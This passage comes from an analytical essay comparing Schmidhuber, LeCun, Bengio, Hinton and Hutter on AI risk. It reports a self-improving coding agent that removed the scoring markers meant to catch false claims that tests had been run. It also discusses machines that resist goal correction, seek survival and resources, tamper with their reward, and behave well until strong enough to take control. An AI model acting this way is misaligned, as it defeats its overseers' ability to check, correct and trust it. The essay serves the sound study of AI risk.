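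LeCun's views on AI risk have changed too little to show much about whether his research program shapes them. The closest thing to a test is his surprise that prediction worked so well for text. Chatbots led Hinton to bring his timeline forward by decades, whereas LeCun concluded that text is unusually easy to predict. Someone who had spent years failing to predict video would naturally think so, so his program can explain why the same evidence moved Hinton and not him. But LeCun had made up his mind by 2019 and might have said the same whatever his research. The success of his own program would be a better test. BestHub reports that he expects world models like JEPA to dominate AI research within five years. If they do, and they learn to plan over weeks instead of seconds, he will no longer have his reason for thinking that dangerous machines are far off, and his calm will depend on the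 guardrails.

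## Schmidhuber: universal AI and self-improvement

Yann LeCun is calm about AI risk because he expects engineers to build guardrails that work. Jürgen Schmidhuber is also calm, but he thinks nobody can make every AI safe. He expects machines to become much cleverer than people, lose interest in us and move into space. Some of this forecast follows directly from a theory of curiosity he has been developing since 1990. The rest depends on assumptions about resources and competition that his theory does little to support.

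### Learning how to learn

As a teenager, Schmidhuber wanted to be a physicist like Einstein. He then decided he could achieve more by building an artificial scientist that would solve the problems he couldn't, and then he could retire. In a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls that his mother told him he was crazy, and that his fellow students later said the same.

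Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis in Munich was about machines that improve the way they learn. When engineers train a network by backpropagation, they choose a number, such as a tenth, that scales each change to the weights, and the network uses it until a person picks another. Schmidhuber wanted a system that would also learn to make such choices, then learn better ways of making them, and so on, which he calls meta-learning. In the thesis he applied it to genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying the most successful ones. His version also bred the programs that did the varying.

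A system that changes how it learns can easily make itself worse. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues guarded against this with the success-story algorithm, which checks from time to time whether the system has earned reward faster since each change than since the one before. If a robot has averaged 3 points an hour since its first change but only 2.5 since its second, the algorithm undoes the second.

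Schmidhuber told BCG that everything needed for a continually self-improving system would fit into about ten lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in near-ordinary language). Someone who believes this is mostly waiting for cheaper computers, whereas Bengio once had a long list of missing parts to wait for. Schmidhuber says that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or a million times cheaper in thirty. ChatGPT gave him little reason to change his mind, because he had long expected the methods of the early 1990s to look impressive once the hardware caught up.

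### Curiosity as compression

In 1990 Schmidhuber described an agent made of two networks, a world model and a controller that chooses actions. The controller can try out a plan in the model before acting, as in LeCun's later design.

The agent also needs a reason to explore. Schmidhuber first rewarded the controller whenever the world model made a wrong prediction, assuming that the model would learn from its errors. But a robot in front of a screen of random static would keep making wrong predictions and collecting rewards forever without learning anything. In 1991 he began rewarding improvements in the predictions instead.

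Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, put this idea in terms of data compression. A program that can predict data can also store it in fewer bits, because it only has to record what it failed to predict. Anyone who knows the law of gravity can describe a falling apple without listing its position at every instant. The curiosity reward is the number of bits that the agent saves by learning something:

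curiosity reward = bits the old compressor needs − bits the new compressor needs

Suppose a robot needs 600 bits to store its history. It then notices that a door opens whenever it presses a certain button, and now it needs only 500, so its reward is the 100 bits saved. Once it has found every pattern it can, further study saves no bits and the reward is zero. The old and new compressors have to be compared on the same history. If the robot had recorded more events and the new compressor needed 650 bits for the longer record, comparing 650 with 600 would hide the progress.

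Under this rule a dark room soon becomes boring, because the robot can already predict it perfectly. Static is boring too, because the robot will never get better at predicting it. The robot does best with things it doesn't understand yet but can learn. Schmidhuber uses the same principle to explain why people tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, and why he grinned at himself in the mirror while learning to juggle.

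Schmidhuber adds the agent's curiosity reward to an external one, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall or a bonus for reaching a goal set by a teacher. He explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful and might "kill the cat".

### AIXI and the Gödel machine

Marcus Hutter developed a theory of the best possible agent around 2000, while working at Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano with money from one of Schmidhuber's grants. His agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. A 3-bit program gets a weight of 1/8 and a 5-bit program gets 1/32, so the first counts four times as much. If these were the only two candidates, and pulling a lever earned 10 points under the first and nothing under the second, the expected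 reward for pulling it would be 8 points.

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. Hutter designed a version that a computer could run in principle, but Schmidhuber puts its typical slowdown at far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Its search procedure is also fixed, so the agent can never find a faster one.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that could replace any part of its own software. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine starts with an ordinary program for doing its job and a utility function, u, that measures how good each outcome is. A typical u is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The machine also has axioms (statements assumed to be true) about its hardware, surroundings, goal and own code.

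While the ordinary program does the job, a second program searches for proofs. It puts together candidate rewrites of the machine's software and tries to prove a statement of this form about each one:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present code)

When it finds a proof, the machine switches. The rewrite can replace everything, including the program that searches for proofs.

The right-hand side of the inequality stops the machine from adopting the first improvement it finds, because the present code would keep searching and might find a better one. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points an hour and has 100 hours left. One rewrite would raise this to 12 points an hour but delete the proof searcher, so switching now would earn 1,200 points. If 20 more hours of searching would find a rewrite that earns 15 points an hour, waiting would earn 20 × 10 + 80 × 15 = 1,400, and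 the robot should wait. If finding that rewrite would take 80 hours, waiting would earn only 80 × 10 + 20 × 15 = 1,100, and the robot should switch now.

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for another. He calls this global optimality. The machine will still miss improvements that it cannot prove, because Gödel showed that any such system of axioms leaves some truths unprovable. The proofs also apply only to the world that the axioms describe. If an axiom wrongly states that a corridor is always empty, the robot can prove that a faster and more dangerous way of driving is better.

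### Any goal will do

The theorem holds for "any formalizable utility function", so it concerns how well the machine will pursue its goal, not whether anyone should want that goal pursued. If the delivery robot earned its points by stealing parcels, the proof would be the same, and the machine would improve itself optimally for stealing.

The machine may also rewrite its own utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber mentions this rule to reassure readers who ask whether the machine could cheat by promising itself huge rewards. The rule is much less reassuring if the people who wrote the goal made a mistake, because the machine would then have a reason to resist correction. Byrnes warned of the same problem with LeCun's planner.

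Two of his other examples describe what Hinton and Bengio would call instrumental goals. In one, a robot that receives reward for as long as it runs looks for petrol and maximises its expected lifetime as a by-product. In the other, a machine that will last 100 years spends ten of them building faster hardware out of "the physical resources of its environment". This is worthwhile if the new hardware is more than 11% faster, because 90 years at 1.11 times the old speed gives about as much computation as 100 years at the old speed. Schmidhuber presents both as sensible planning. He had shown mathematically why a capable machine might try to stay on and acquire resources long before Hinton's public warnings.

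### From proof to testing

In practice, most changes to an AI system can't be proven to help. A search tool may improve one coding program and make another worse, depending on how each program's language model was trained. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each change instead of requiring proof that it would help.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one that scores well and has few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better agent later. The best agent's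 ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues had drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had learned to edit files more precisely, make several attempts and choose the best one. When the researchers swapped in a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%, so the changes also helped with a different model.

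The language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to modify never changed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists later systems, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

Schmidhuber co-authored the 2025 paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. If agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 45%, and agent B solves 40% but its descendants average 55%, the system gives priority to building on B. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the 2025 paper's theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true long-run value of each family of agents could do what a Gödel machine does. A real system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has tested.

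According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%). A successor by another team, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), scored 78.3% on the same set and 93.3% on Polyglot. These figures don't show how much better the method became, because the two systems used different language models. With only 60 tasks, chance alone could also easily move the 56.7% score by ten percentage points.

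All these systems resemble Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s more than his Gödel machine, because they make a change and then see whether it helped. Some researchers still want proof that a change will help. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a self-improvement scheme for language models and offers a proof that it is equivalent to the Gödel machine. But even a perfect proof of improvement doesn't show that the goal is good, and when a system relies on tests instead, the improvement itself may not be real. Zhang and colleagues tried using their system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where three of the five researchers worked, reported that one agent got a good score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to catch false claims.

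The researchers ran everything in sandboxes and found no sign of malicious behaviour. But they warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could make an agent's faults worse with each generation. This is a modest, practical version of the worry about a Gödel machine with a bad goal.

### Why he expects them to leave

Schmidhuber applies his theory of curiosity to superintelligent machines much as he does to a robot in a room. The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) quotes him as saying that AIs will be "super interested" in people as long as the AIs don't understand life and civilisation. People are full of patterns that a curious machine has not yet learned, so studying them brings a large reward, which shrinks as the machine learns. He expects the machines to turn to one another after that, and to go into space for energy, because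 there is a billion times more sunlight there than on Earth.

Schmidhuber told CNBC that he spent hours trying to calm Elon Musk with this argument, according to Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*. He added that people should worry about beings who resemble them and share their goals, because such beings either cooperate or compete, and war is the extreme form of competition. He thinks this is also why politicians care mostly about other politicians.

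The AIs Schmidhuber has in mind choose many of their own goals. In the 2024 talk, he compares them with babies, who learn by inventing experiments rather than by downloading data from Facebook. He thinks AIs without this freedom will never be as clever as AIs that have it. If he is right, a company that restricted its AIs' freedom to choose goals would fall behind one that didn't.

### Would losing interest protect people?

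The forecast depends on the machines getting bored with people before doing them much harm. But eight billion people keep doing new things, so the machines may have something to learn about them for a very long time. A curious agent also learns by experiment. When The Hindu asked whether AI could learn morals, Schmidhuber said that we let children explore and punish them when they use a lens to burn ants. A child who does this has nothing against the ants and is only curious about what will happen. People would have to teach curious machines not to treat humans the same way. Schmidhuber also conceded in his answer that nobody can prove that a pupil cleverer than its parents will always do the right thing.

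Boredom would not solve the problem either, because a machine can lose interest in people and still have a use for what they have. Schmidhuber's own formula adds an external reward to the curiosity reward. When a robot has learned all it can about a forest, its curiosity reward from the forest is zero, but it may still get an external reward for taking the wood. Similarly, dam builders can flood a pond without being interested in its frogs or disliking them. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether people might die out as the Neanderthals did, he replied that there are still lots of frogs, but admitted that people have accidentally exterminated many species.

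Schmidhuber's best reply is that nearly all matter and energy lies beyond Earth. This is true, and it is a good reason to think that machines already in space would not come back to fight over the Earth. But they will start here, and the nearest resources are usually the easiest to get. Suppose that machines begin by using a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and double their use every year. They would need all of it after about 20 years, and a billion times as much after another 30. Unless they had moved most of their activity off the planet during the first 20 years, they would be competing with every plant on Earth for sunlight long before they ran short of it in space.

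Similarity also doesn't predict conflict well. People compete with rats for grain and with weeds for fields, though they have little in common with either. Competition arises when both sides need the same things, and people and machines both need electricity, metals and land. Even if the machines found people dull, people would also matter to them because they could switch machines off or build new ones that might be serious rivals.

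Even if everything went as Schmidhuber hopes, people would permanently lose control over nearly all of the future. Hinton and Bengio would count that as a large part of the disaster they warn about. Schmidhuber doesn't mind, because he approves of machine successors.

### Many machines with many goals

Schmidhuber gave blunt answers about risk in a 2011 written exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied "Low for the next few months". Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they build it, he said that all attempts to make sure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed".

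This answer follows from the Gödel machine, which works with any utility function. He argued that once somebody posts practical code for such a machine, many users will give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with what people want. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which machines multiply, and the survivors would define in hindsight which values are good.

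He is probably right that proving one machine friendly would not protect people from all the others. But the argument is much less comforting about what happens next, because competition favours the machines that grow fastest, and caring about people slows growth. If one AI grows by 10% a year and another by 9% because it spends some of its resources on looking after people, the first will be about two and a half times as large as the second after a century, and nearly a hundred times as large after five centuries.

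Having many AIs could still make people safer. No single machine could easily seize everything, and people could use some AIs to restrain others. Schmidhuber made this point to The Guardian in May 2023, saying that people could fight bad actors with the same tools those actors use. This works as long as the AIs protecting people are strong enough, which runaway competition does not guarantee.

A reader of the 2011 exchange noticed a tension in it. Schmidhuber also gave a high probability, over the next few decades, that an AI of roughly human level would improve itself to "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours or days. In that case, the first AI to do it might take over before it had any competitors. Another reader answered that the world is a big place and that an AI with no physical means could hit many practical obstacles. In Schmidhuber's scenario, many machines could also start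 at about the same time because the code would be public. But if progress took days, a lead of one week might be decisive. The recent systems are much slower than this, and Zhang and colleagues needed two weeks to improve the software around a fixed language model.

In 2024 an audience member asked Schmidhuber how people could prevent the malicious use of AI. He said they couldn't, because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions, some of whom are at war. He added that hydrogen bombs worry him much more than any AI weapon in sight, and that about 95% of AI research aims to make people's lives easier. He argued that companies want to sell things and customers buy what they think is good for them, so there is "a tremendous bias in humankind towards good AI".

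That bias is real and explains much of why most AI products are useful. But it protects people only while the machines or their owners need customers, and the most capable AIs will have no customers once they set their own goals and build their own factories in space, as Schmidhuber predicts they will.

Schmidhuber is therefore calm for almost entirely different reasons than LeCun. They agree on much of the engineering. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck in June 2026, Schmidhuber said that language models are very good at prediction but that this is only half the problem, because acting in the world requires a controller that plans with a world model. But LeCun relies on guardrails to control such planners, and Schmidhuber thinks that somebody will always build one without them. If Schmidhuber is right, LeCun loses his main reason for being calm. Their arguments are separate, so their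 views count as two opinions rather than one, but each has to reject much of the other's case.

### Where his calm comes from

Schmidhuber's work on meta-learning, curiosity and the Gödel machine came before his 2011 answers about risk, which looks like good evidence on ORDER, but an older ambition may explain both the work and the answers. He has wanted to build an AI smarter than himself since he was 15, according to the biography for his keynote at ICLR, a machine learning conference (*Invited Talk # 1*, 2026). Someone with that ambition might choose to work on superhuman machines and might also be slow to fear them. In that case, his research program would not explain his calm about risk.

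MECHANISM gives the clearest link. Few people would predict, as Schmidhuber does, that superintelligent machines will get bored with humanity unless they already thought of curiosity as a reward that fades with learning. His claim that nobody can keep all AIs friendly follows just as directly from a design that accepts any goal. However, the machines' boredom would protect people only if the machines found what they needed in space before taking it from the Earth. That is a guess about costs and timing, and nothing in the theory of compression supports it. His program also provides good arguments for the opposing view, such as the machine that turns its surroundings into hardware, and other researchers have used universal AI to argue that such agents are dangerous.

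We learn little from CHANGE, because Schmidhuber has hardly changed his mind. He gave much the same forecast in 2017 and 2024, and on the podcast in 2026 he still predicted self-replicating machines in space. Chatbots did not change his view, and in 2024 he called them "nothing compared to what we are going to see". One part of his program changed when he and his colleagues replaced proof with testing in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but his view of the risk apparently stayed the same. That should not count against the explanation, because his calm never depended on proofs. It depends on his view of where clever machines will want to go, which his experiments have not tested.

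## Researchers who share a program but disagree about risk

Marcus Hutter developed his theory of the best possible agent at Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano. In 2022 he and two colleagues argued that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeking agent would probably leave people without enough energy to survive. Schmidhuber starts from much the same mathematics but expects such machines to lose interest in people and go into space. The TRANSFER test checks whether disagreements like this one are rare, as they should be if research programs explain their members' views of AI risk.

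### One agenda in 2021

In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the written version of their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton expected bigger networks and more data to improve existing systems a lot, but they thought scaling alone could not overcome some "fundamental deficiencies". Networks needed too many labelled examples, or too many trials when they learned from reward. They performed badly when conditions differed from their training data, whereas people adjust after a few examples. They did best at system 1 tasks such as recognising objects, while work on system 2 was "still in its infancy".

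The three men agreed on this list, but the solutions they suggested came from their separate programs, so each could sign the article while expecting his own solution to matter most. Hinton had worked on grouping neurons into units that each represent a whole object, and on "fast weights", which change quickly and then fade, giving a network a short-term memory. LeCun had long used energy functions, which the article recommends for predicting video. The passages on system 2 and on discovering causes closely follow Bengio's work.

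Two years later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton no longer considered the need for many examples a serious weakness. Bengio thought little remained on the list of weaknesses except system 2, while LeCun thought the list still applied.

In their 2021 lecture, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio wrote that text is much easier to predict than video, and called the problem of representing everything that might happen next in a video "essentially an unsolved problem". So LeCun's use of this contrast today isn't an excuse he found after chatbots succeeded. But Hinton and Bengio became alarmed despite having made the same claim, so believing that video is much harder than text can't be enough to keep a researcher calm.

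In the 2021 lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton also noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was still tiny compared with the human brain. If a brain has about 100 trillion connections, GPT-3 had one weight for every 570 connections. At the time, this suggested that networks had a long way to grow. In 2023, Hinton used the same kind of comparison to argue that networks might already learn better than brains.

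The agenda describes what machines should be able to learn, but it has no section on what goals they should have or how to keep those goals safe. The three men therefore shared a view of methods and, by implication, a similar view of timing, but they could accept the whole agenda without agreeing about control. When chatbots upset their shared view of timing, the agenda gave them no other basis for agreeing about risk.

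The laureates may have agreed less than they appear to, because an article with three authors is usually a compromise. Even so, TRANSFER fails for the program they described as shared.

### Three uses of a world model

LeCun, Schmidhuber and Bengio all want machines to have a world model, so we can run the test on this narrower idea. Suppose a storm has cut power to part of a town, and all three designs use the same world model. It predicts that closing switch A will restore power in 5 minutes, with a 2% chance of cutting power to the hospital. Closing switch B will take 20 minutes and is safe for the hospital. The model's predictions for switch C are very uncertain.

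LeCun's planner chooses the switch with the lowest expected cost. If each minute without power has a cost of 1 and cutting off the hospital has a cost of 1,000, switch A has an expected cost of 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25 and switch B has a cost of 20, so the planner closes B. If the engineers forgot to include the hospital, it closes A. Schmidhuber's controller earns a reward for restoring power and another for learning, so it closes C if the reward for learning what C does is greater than the reward lost to the delay. Bengio's Predictor reports A's 5-minute outage, its 2% risk of cutting off the hospital, and the uncertainty about C, and an engineer decides which switch to close.

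The forecasts are identical in all three cases. The men disagree about what to connect to them.

| | What chooses the action | Where the goals come from | Why people should be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A planner | Costs that engineers write | The costs include guardrails |
| Schmidhuber | A controller | Outside reward and curiosity | Machines lose interest in people |
| Bengio | People, or an agent behind a guardrail | The users | The predictor is honest and has no goals |

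We can therefore infer little about a researcher's view of risk from a belief in world models, since one of these three is alarmed and two are calm. The programs would match the views much better if we defined each program by how it attaches goals, but that explanation would be circular, because a belief about how to attach goals safely is already an answer to the fourth question. Schmidhuber is a partial exception, because he gave his agents curiosity to make them explore, not to make them safe, whereas Bengio insisted on a predictor without goals only after he had become alarmed.

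### Hinton's closest peers

John Hopfield and Terrence Sejnowski are closer to Hinton's early program than Bengio, LeCun or Schmidhuber are. In 1982, Hopfield, a physicist, described a network that stores memories as low-energy states. Given part of a pattern, it settles into the nearest complete one. Hinton and Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine added randomness and hidden units to that design. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

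Hopfield broadly shares Hinton's alarm. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which Hinton declined to sign. After the Nobel announcement, he said he found recent advances unnerving because people did not understand the systems well enough to know their limits or control them. This is a natural worry for someone who has studied how large collections of simple parts behave in ways that can't be seen in any single part. It doesn't rely on either of Hinton's main arguments, about digital copies and instrumental goals. The letter also came out more than a month before Hinton's public warnings, so Hopfield may well have reached his view separately.

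Sejnowski's writing on language models has focused on whether they understand anything, and he has suggested that a conversation with one may reflect the intelligence of the person asking the questions. Somebody could believe that and be either calm or alarmed about extinction, so it would be wrong to count him on either side.

The brain researchers mentioned earlier also disagree about AI risk. Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who wrote with LeCun that machines would not want to dominate, studies the brain's circuits and wants AI research to draw on them. Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's planner, works on the safety of brain-like AI and is alarmed about the risk.

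Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta to build machines based on the neocortex, argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world, while drives such as fear and hunger come from older parts of the brain. He sees little existential risk in a machine that copies only the neocortex, because he thinks it would have no drive to survive or take control. Byrnes also separates the brain's learning from its drives. But he expects people to build machines that act, so somebody will have to write their drives, and he thinks nobody knows how to write safe ones. The two share much of their picture of the brain but disagree about the danger because they differ over what engineers will add to a machine based on the neocortex.

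### Danger from the mathematics of universal AI

Universal AI is a cleaner test than brain research because anyone can work out what follows from its definitions. Some people who did so found dangerous behaviour.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examined what a universal agent would do if it could tamper with its own senses. Mark Ring worked at Schmidhuber's institute, and Schmidhuber co-edited the conference volume that included the paper. Ring and Orseau started from Hutter's agent AIXI and gave it a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's inputs that the agent can program to show it anything.

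An agent that seeks reward will use the box to show itself the maximum reward, which is 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau worked out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Using the box is worth more than P × 1, where P is the probability the agent gives to the box being real. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where r is the average reward from honest work. (The second term generously assumes full reward in every world without a box.) Comparing the two, the agent will use the box at the latest when:

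P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will cheat by the time it is 67% sure. If it earns 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91% sure. Making honest work more rewarding delays cheating but does not prevent it if the agent can become sure enough.

Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in an agent that pursues a fixed goal, because it can show itself evidence that it has succeeded. An agent designed to predict its inputs will feed itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box, since inputs it made up contain no information about the world.

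Ring and Orseau then made the agent's own code part of the world, so that events could damage or rewrite it. An agent with a perfect supply of fake reward can lose that supply only if the program that maintains it is damaged or changed. In a simplified case, they showed that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They suggest that an agent with a goal might find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

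Their result is limited. The survival argument assumes that a damaged agent turns into one particular program, which always shows itself zero reward, and that the intact agent already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Also, an agent that wants to survive might need only a secure place and a power supply.

The paper is partly good news for Schmidhuber. The agent that came out best is closely related to his curious machines, and Ring and Orseau concluded that seeking knowledge may be the most suitable goal for a general AI. But they meant that such an agent does what its designers intended, not that it is harmless. Schmidhuber's agents also receive an outside reward, which is still open to tampering, and Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that the Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using the delusion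 box.

Bill Hibbard proposed a fix in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did in the 1950s when researchers wired a lever to their brains.) Under his proposal, the agent values the state of the world as represented in its model, rather than the inputs it receives. An agent that wants a clean river then gains nothing by showing itself pictures of one, because its model still contains the dirty river. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

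LeCun's planner works roughly this way, because it computes costs for the states its world model predicts. It may therefore be less prone to this kind of self-deception than a machine that maximizes a reward signal, although Byrnes's objection to its costs would still apply.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that whether AIXI seeks or avoids its own death can depend on how the designer scales the rewards. Death amounts to receiving zero reward from then on. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, being alive is at least as good as being dead, and the agent protects itself. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent still ranks living outcomes in the same order, but death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. This complicates the claim that all agents must want to survive. It offers little reassurance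 in practice, because companies are unlikely to sell an agent that tries to destroy itself.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

In a 2022 paper, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an AI agent tampering with its reward could lead to human extinction. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument in an essay for The Decoder, using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Because the box is always right, this setup assumes away the usual difficulty of saying what people want.

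So far, the agent's rewards have perfectly matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, conclude that the number the camera sees is the one that matters, and start working to make the camera see a 1 forever.

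In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out the six assumptions that this argument needs:

1. The agent can think up explanations of where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands that information can be worth paying for.
3. It has no overwhelming built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
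4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan for seizing control of its reward exists, and it can find one.
6. It can beat less capable opponents at a contest that it is possible to win.

The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Giving up one reward to run an experiment is a large loss for an agent that cares about only its next five rewards, but a trivial one for an agent that cares about the next million.

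In the argument's last steps, the agent comes into conflict with people. Even an agent that controls its camera can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, breakdowns and human interference. If more energy would raise its chance of keeping the reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, it has a reason to take that energy, and its goal gives it no reason to stop, even though people need some of the same energy to grow food.

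This conclusion directly contradicts Schmidhuber's forecast. An agent like the one Cohen and Hutter describe might well go to space for energy, but it would have no reason to leave Earth's energy unused.

Cohen also rejects the hope that rival machines would protect people by keeping one another in check. He said on Hear This Idea that if the weaker machines also pursue reward, a stronger one could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they don't interfere, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong machines could make the same bargain. His argument assumes that machines can trust each other to keep a deal, which he does not show, but it is a serious problem for Schmidhuber's suggestion that people can use good AIs to fight bad ones.

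If Cohen is right, LeCun also can't rely on his plan to learn from the failures of weaker machines. Cohen doubts that an agent too weak to take over would try anything suspicious, because if it did, people would switch it off and it would lose its future reward. Engineers could therefore test a long series of machines, find them well behaved and learn nothing about what a stronger one would do.

Many researchers doubt that trained systems want reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but the system need not want the reward itself, just as a dog bred for its skill at tricks need not know or care that anyone was selecting for it. Cohen answered that an agent facing new tasks has to work out each time what counts as success. Whatever observation it treats as evidence of success plays the role of reward, and the agent can tamper with that observation. His reply works for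 agents that have to discover their goals as they go, but it is weaker for systems whose goals were already fixed in training. Cohen accepts that his third assumption fails for narrow systems such as chess programs.

The argument seems sound if all six assumptions hold, but it does not show that they will. Cohen had himself designed an agent that violates the second. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Hutter and Badri Vellambi, accepts that AIXI ends up seizing its reward and describes an alternative agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. This agent seeks only reward it receives before the door opens, so it has no use for power over the outside world. Its designers could prove this only for a version that no computer could run.

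The argument also does not predict when sufficiently advanced agents will arrive. Cohen said on the podcast that it was plausible, though not particularly likely, that they were 80 years away. His mathematics concerns whether designers can make goals safe, so someone who expects such agents to take many decades could accept all of it.

TRANSFER fails more clearly here than anywhere else. Hutter argues that such agents would be lethal under plausible assumptions, while Schmidhuber is calm. Neither man could accept the mathematics and believe that a capable agent is harmless whatever its goal. They disagree about what goals the machines will have and whether the Earth's resources will matter to those goals. Cohen later worked with Bengio on limiting the harm an agent can do, so part of the case for Bengio's remedy came from the theory that Schmidhuber's institute supported. The warnings from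 universal AI and from Bengio's group are therefore not entirely independent evidence.

### Surveys of what experts think

A survey that recorded each researcher's research program and view of AI risk would test the explanation much better than individual cases do, but the best-known studies measured other things.

The oldest evidence concerns methods. The writer Martin Ford, who had interviewed leading AI researchers for a book, observed that those who worked on deep learning tended to expect future progress to come from neural networks (reported in Mind Matters, 2019). This fits the idea that research programs shape expectations, although people who expect neural networks to succeed are also more likely to work on them.

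Carla Zoe Cremer studied the same disagreement more systematically in a 2021 paper. In 2019 and early 2020, she interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning could lead to a machine that matches average adults on the cognitive tests relevant to work. Together they named 40 limitations of deep learning. The optimists tended to stress scale, and the pessimists tended to think the field needed new ideas. Cremer traced their disagreement to five open scientific questions, including how well networks can generalise and whether planning will emerge without anyone designing it. Several of these questions also appear in the laureates' lecture. But she finished her interviews before GPT-3 came out, and they covered what deep learning can do, not how dangerous it would be.

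In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether discussion would bring people's views on AI risk closer together. It recruited 11 experts in relevant subjects who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with outstanding records on other questions. The two groups spent eight weeks exchanging arguments and looking for questions that might settle the dispute.

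By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had changed its estimate much. One of the best questions they found would be answered by 2030, but the answer could be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. Yet when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less final than extinction, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The two groups mostly disagreed about how quickly things would go wrong and how badly. These estimates predate 2025, so they don't reflect more recent developments in AI.

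The institute has also set up a standing panel of AI experts, which could in principle be used to compare fields. But its staff replied under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they tend to study risk in separate projects, so that they can bring in people who know the subject well.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has the largest sample. It surveyed 2,778 authors who had presented at top AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. A journal published the full analysis later, but the respondents answered in 2023, so their answers should not be read as current opinion.

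Depending on how the survey put the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. It is easy to sort Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber into the alarmed and the calm, but the same division would misdescribe these respondents.

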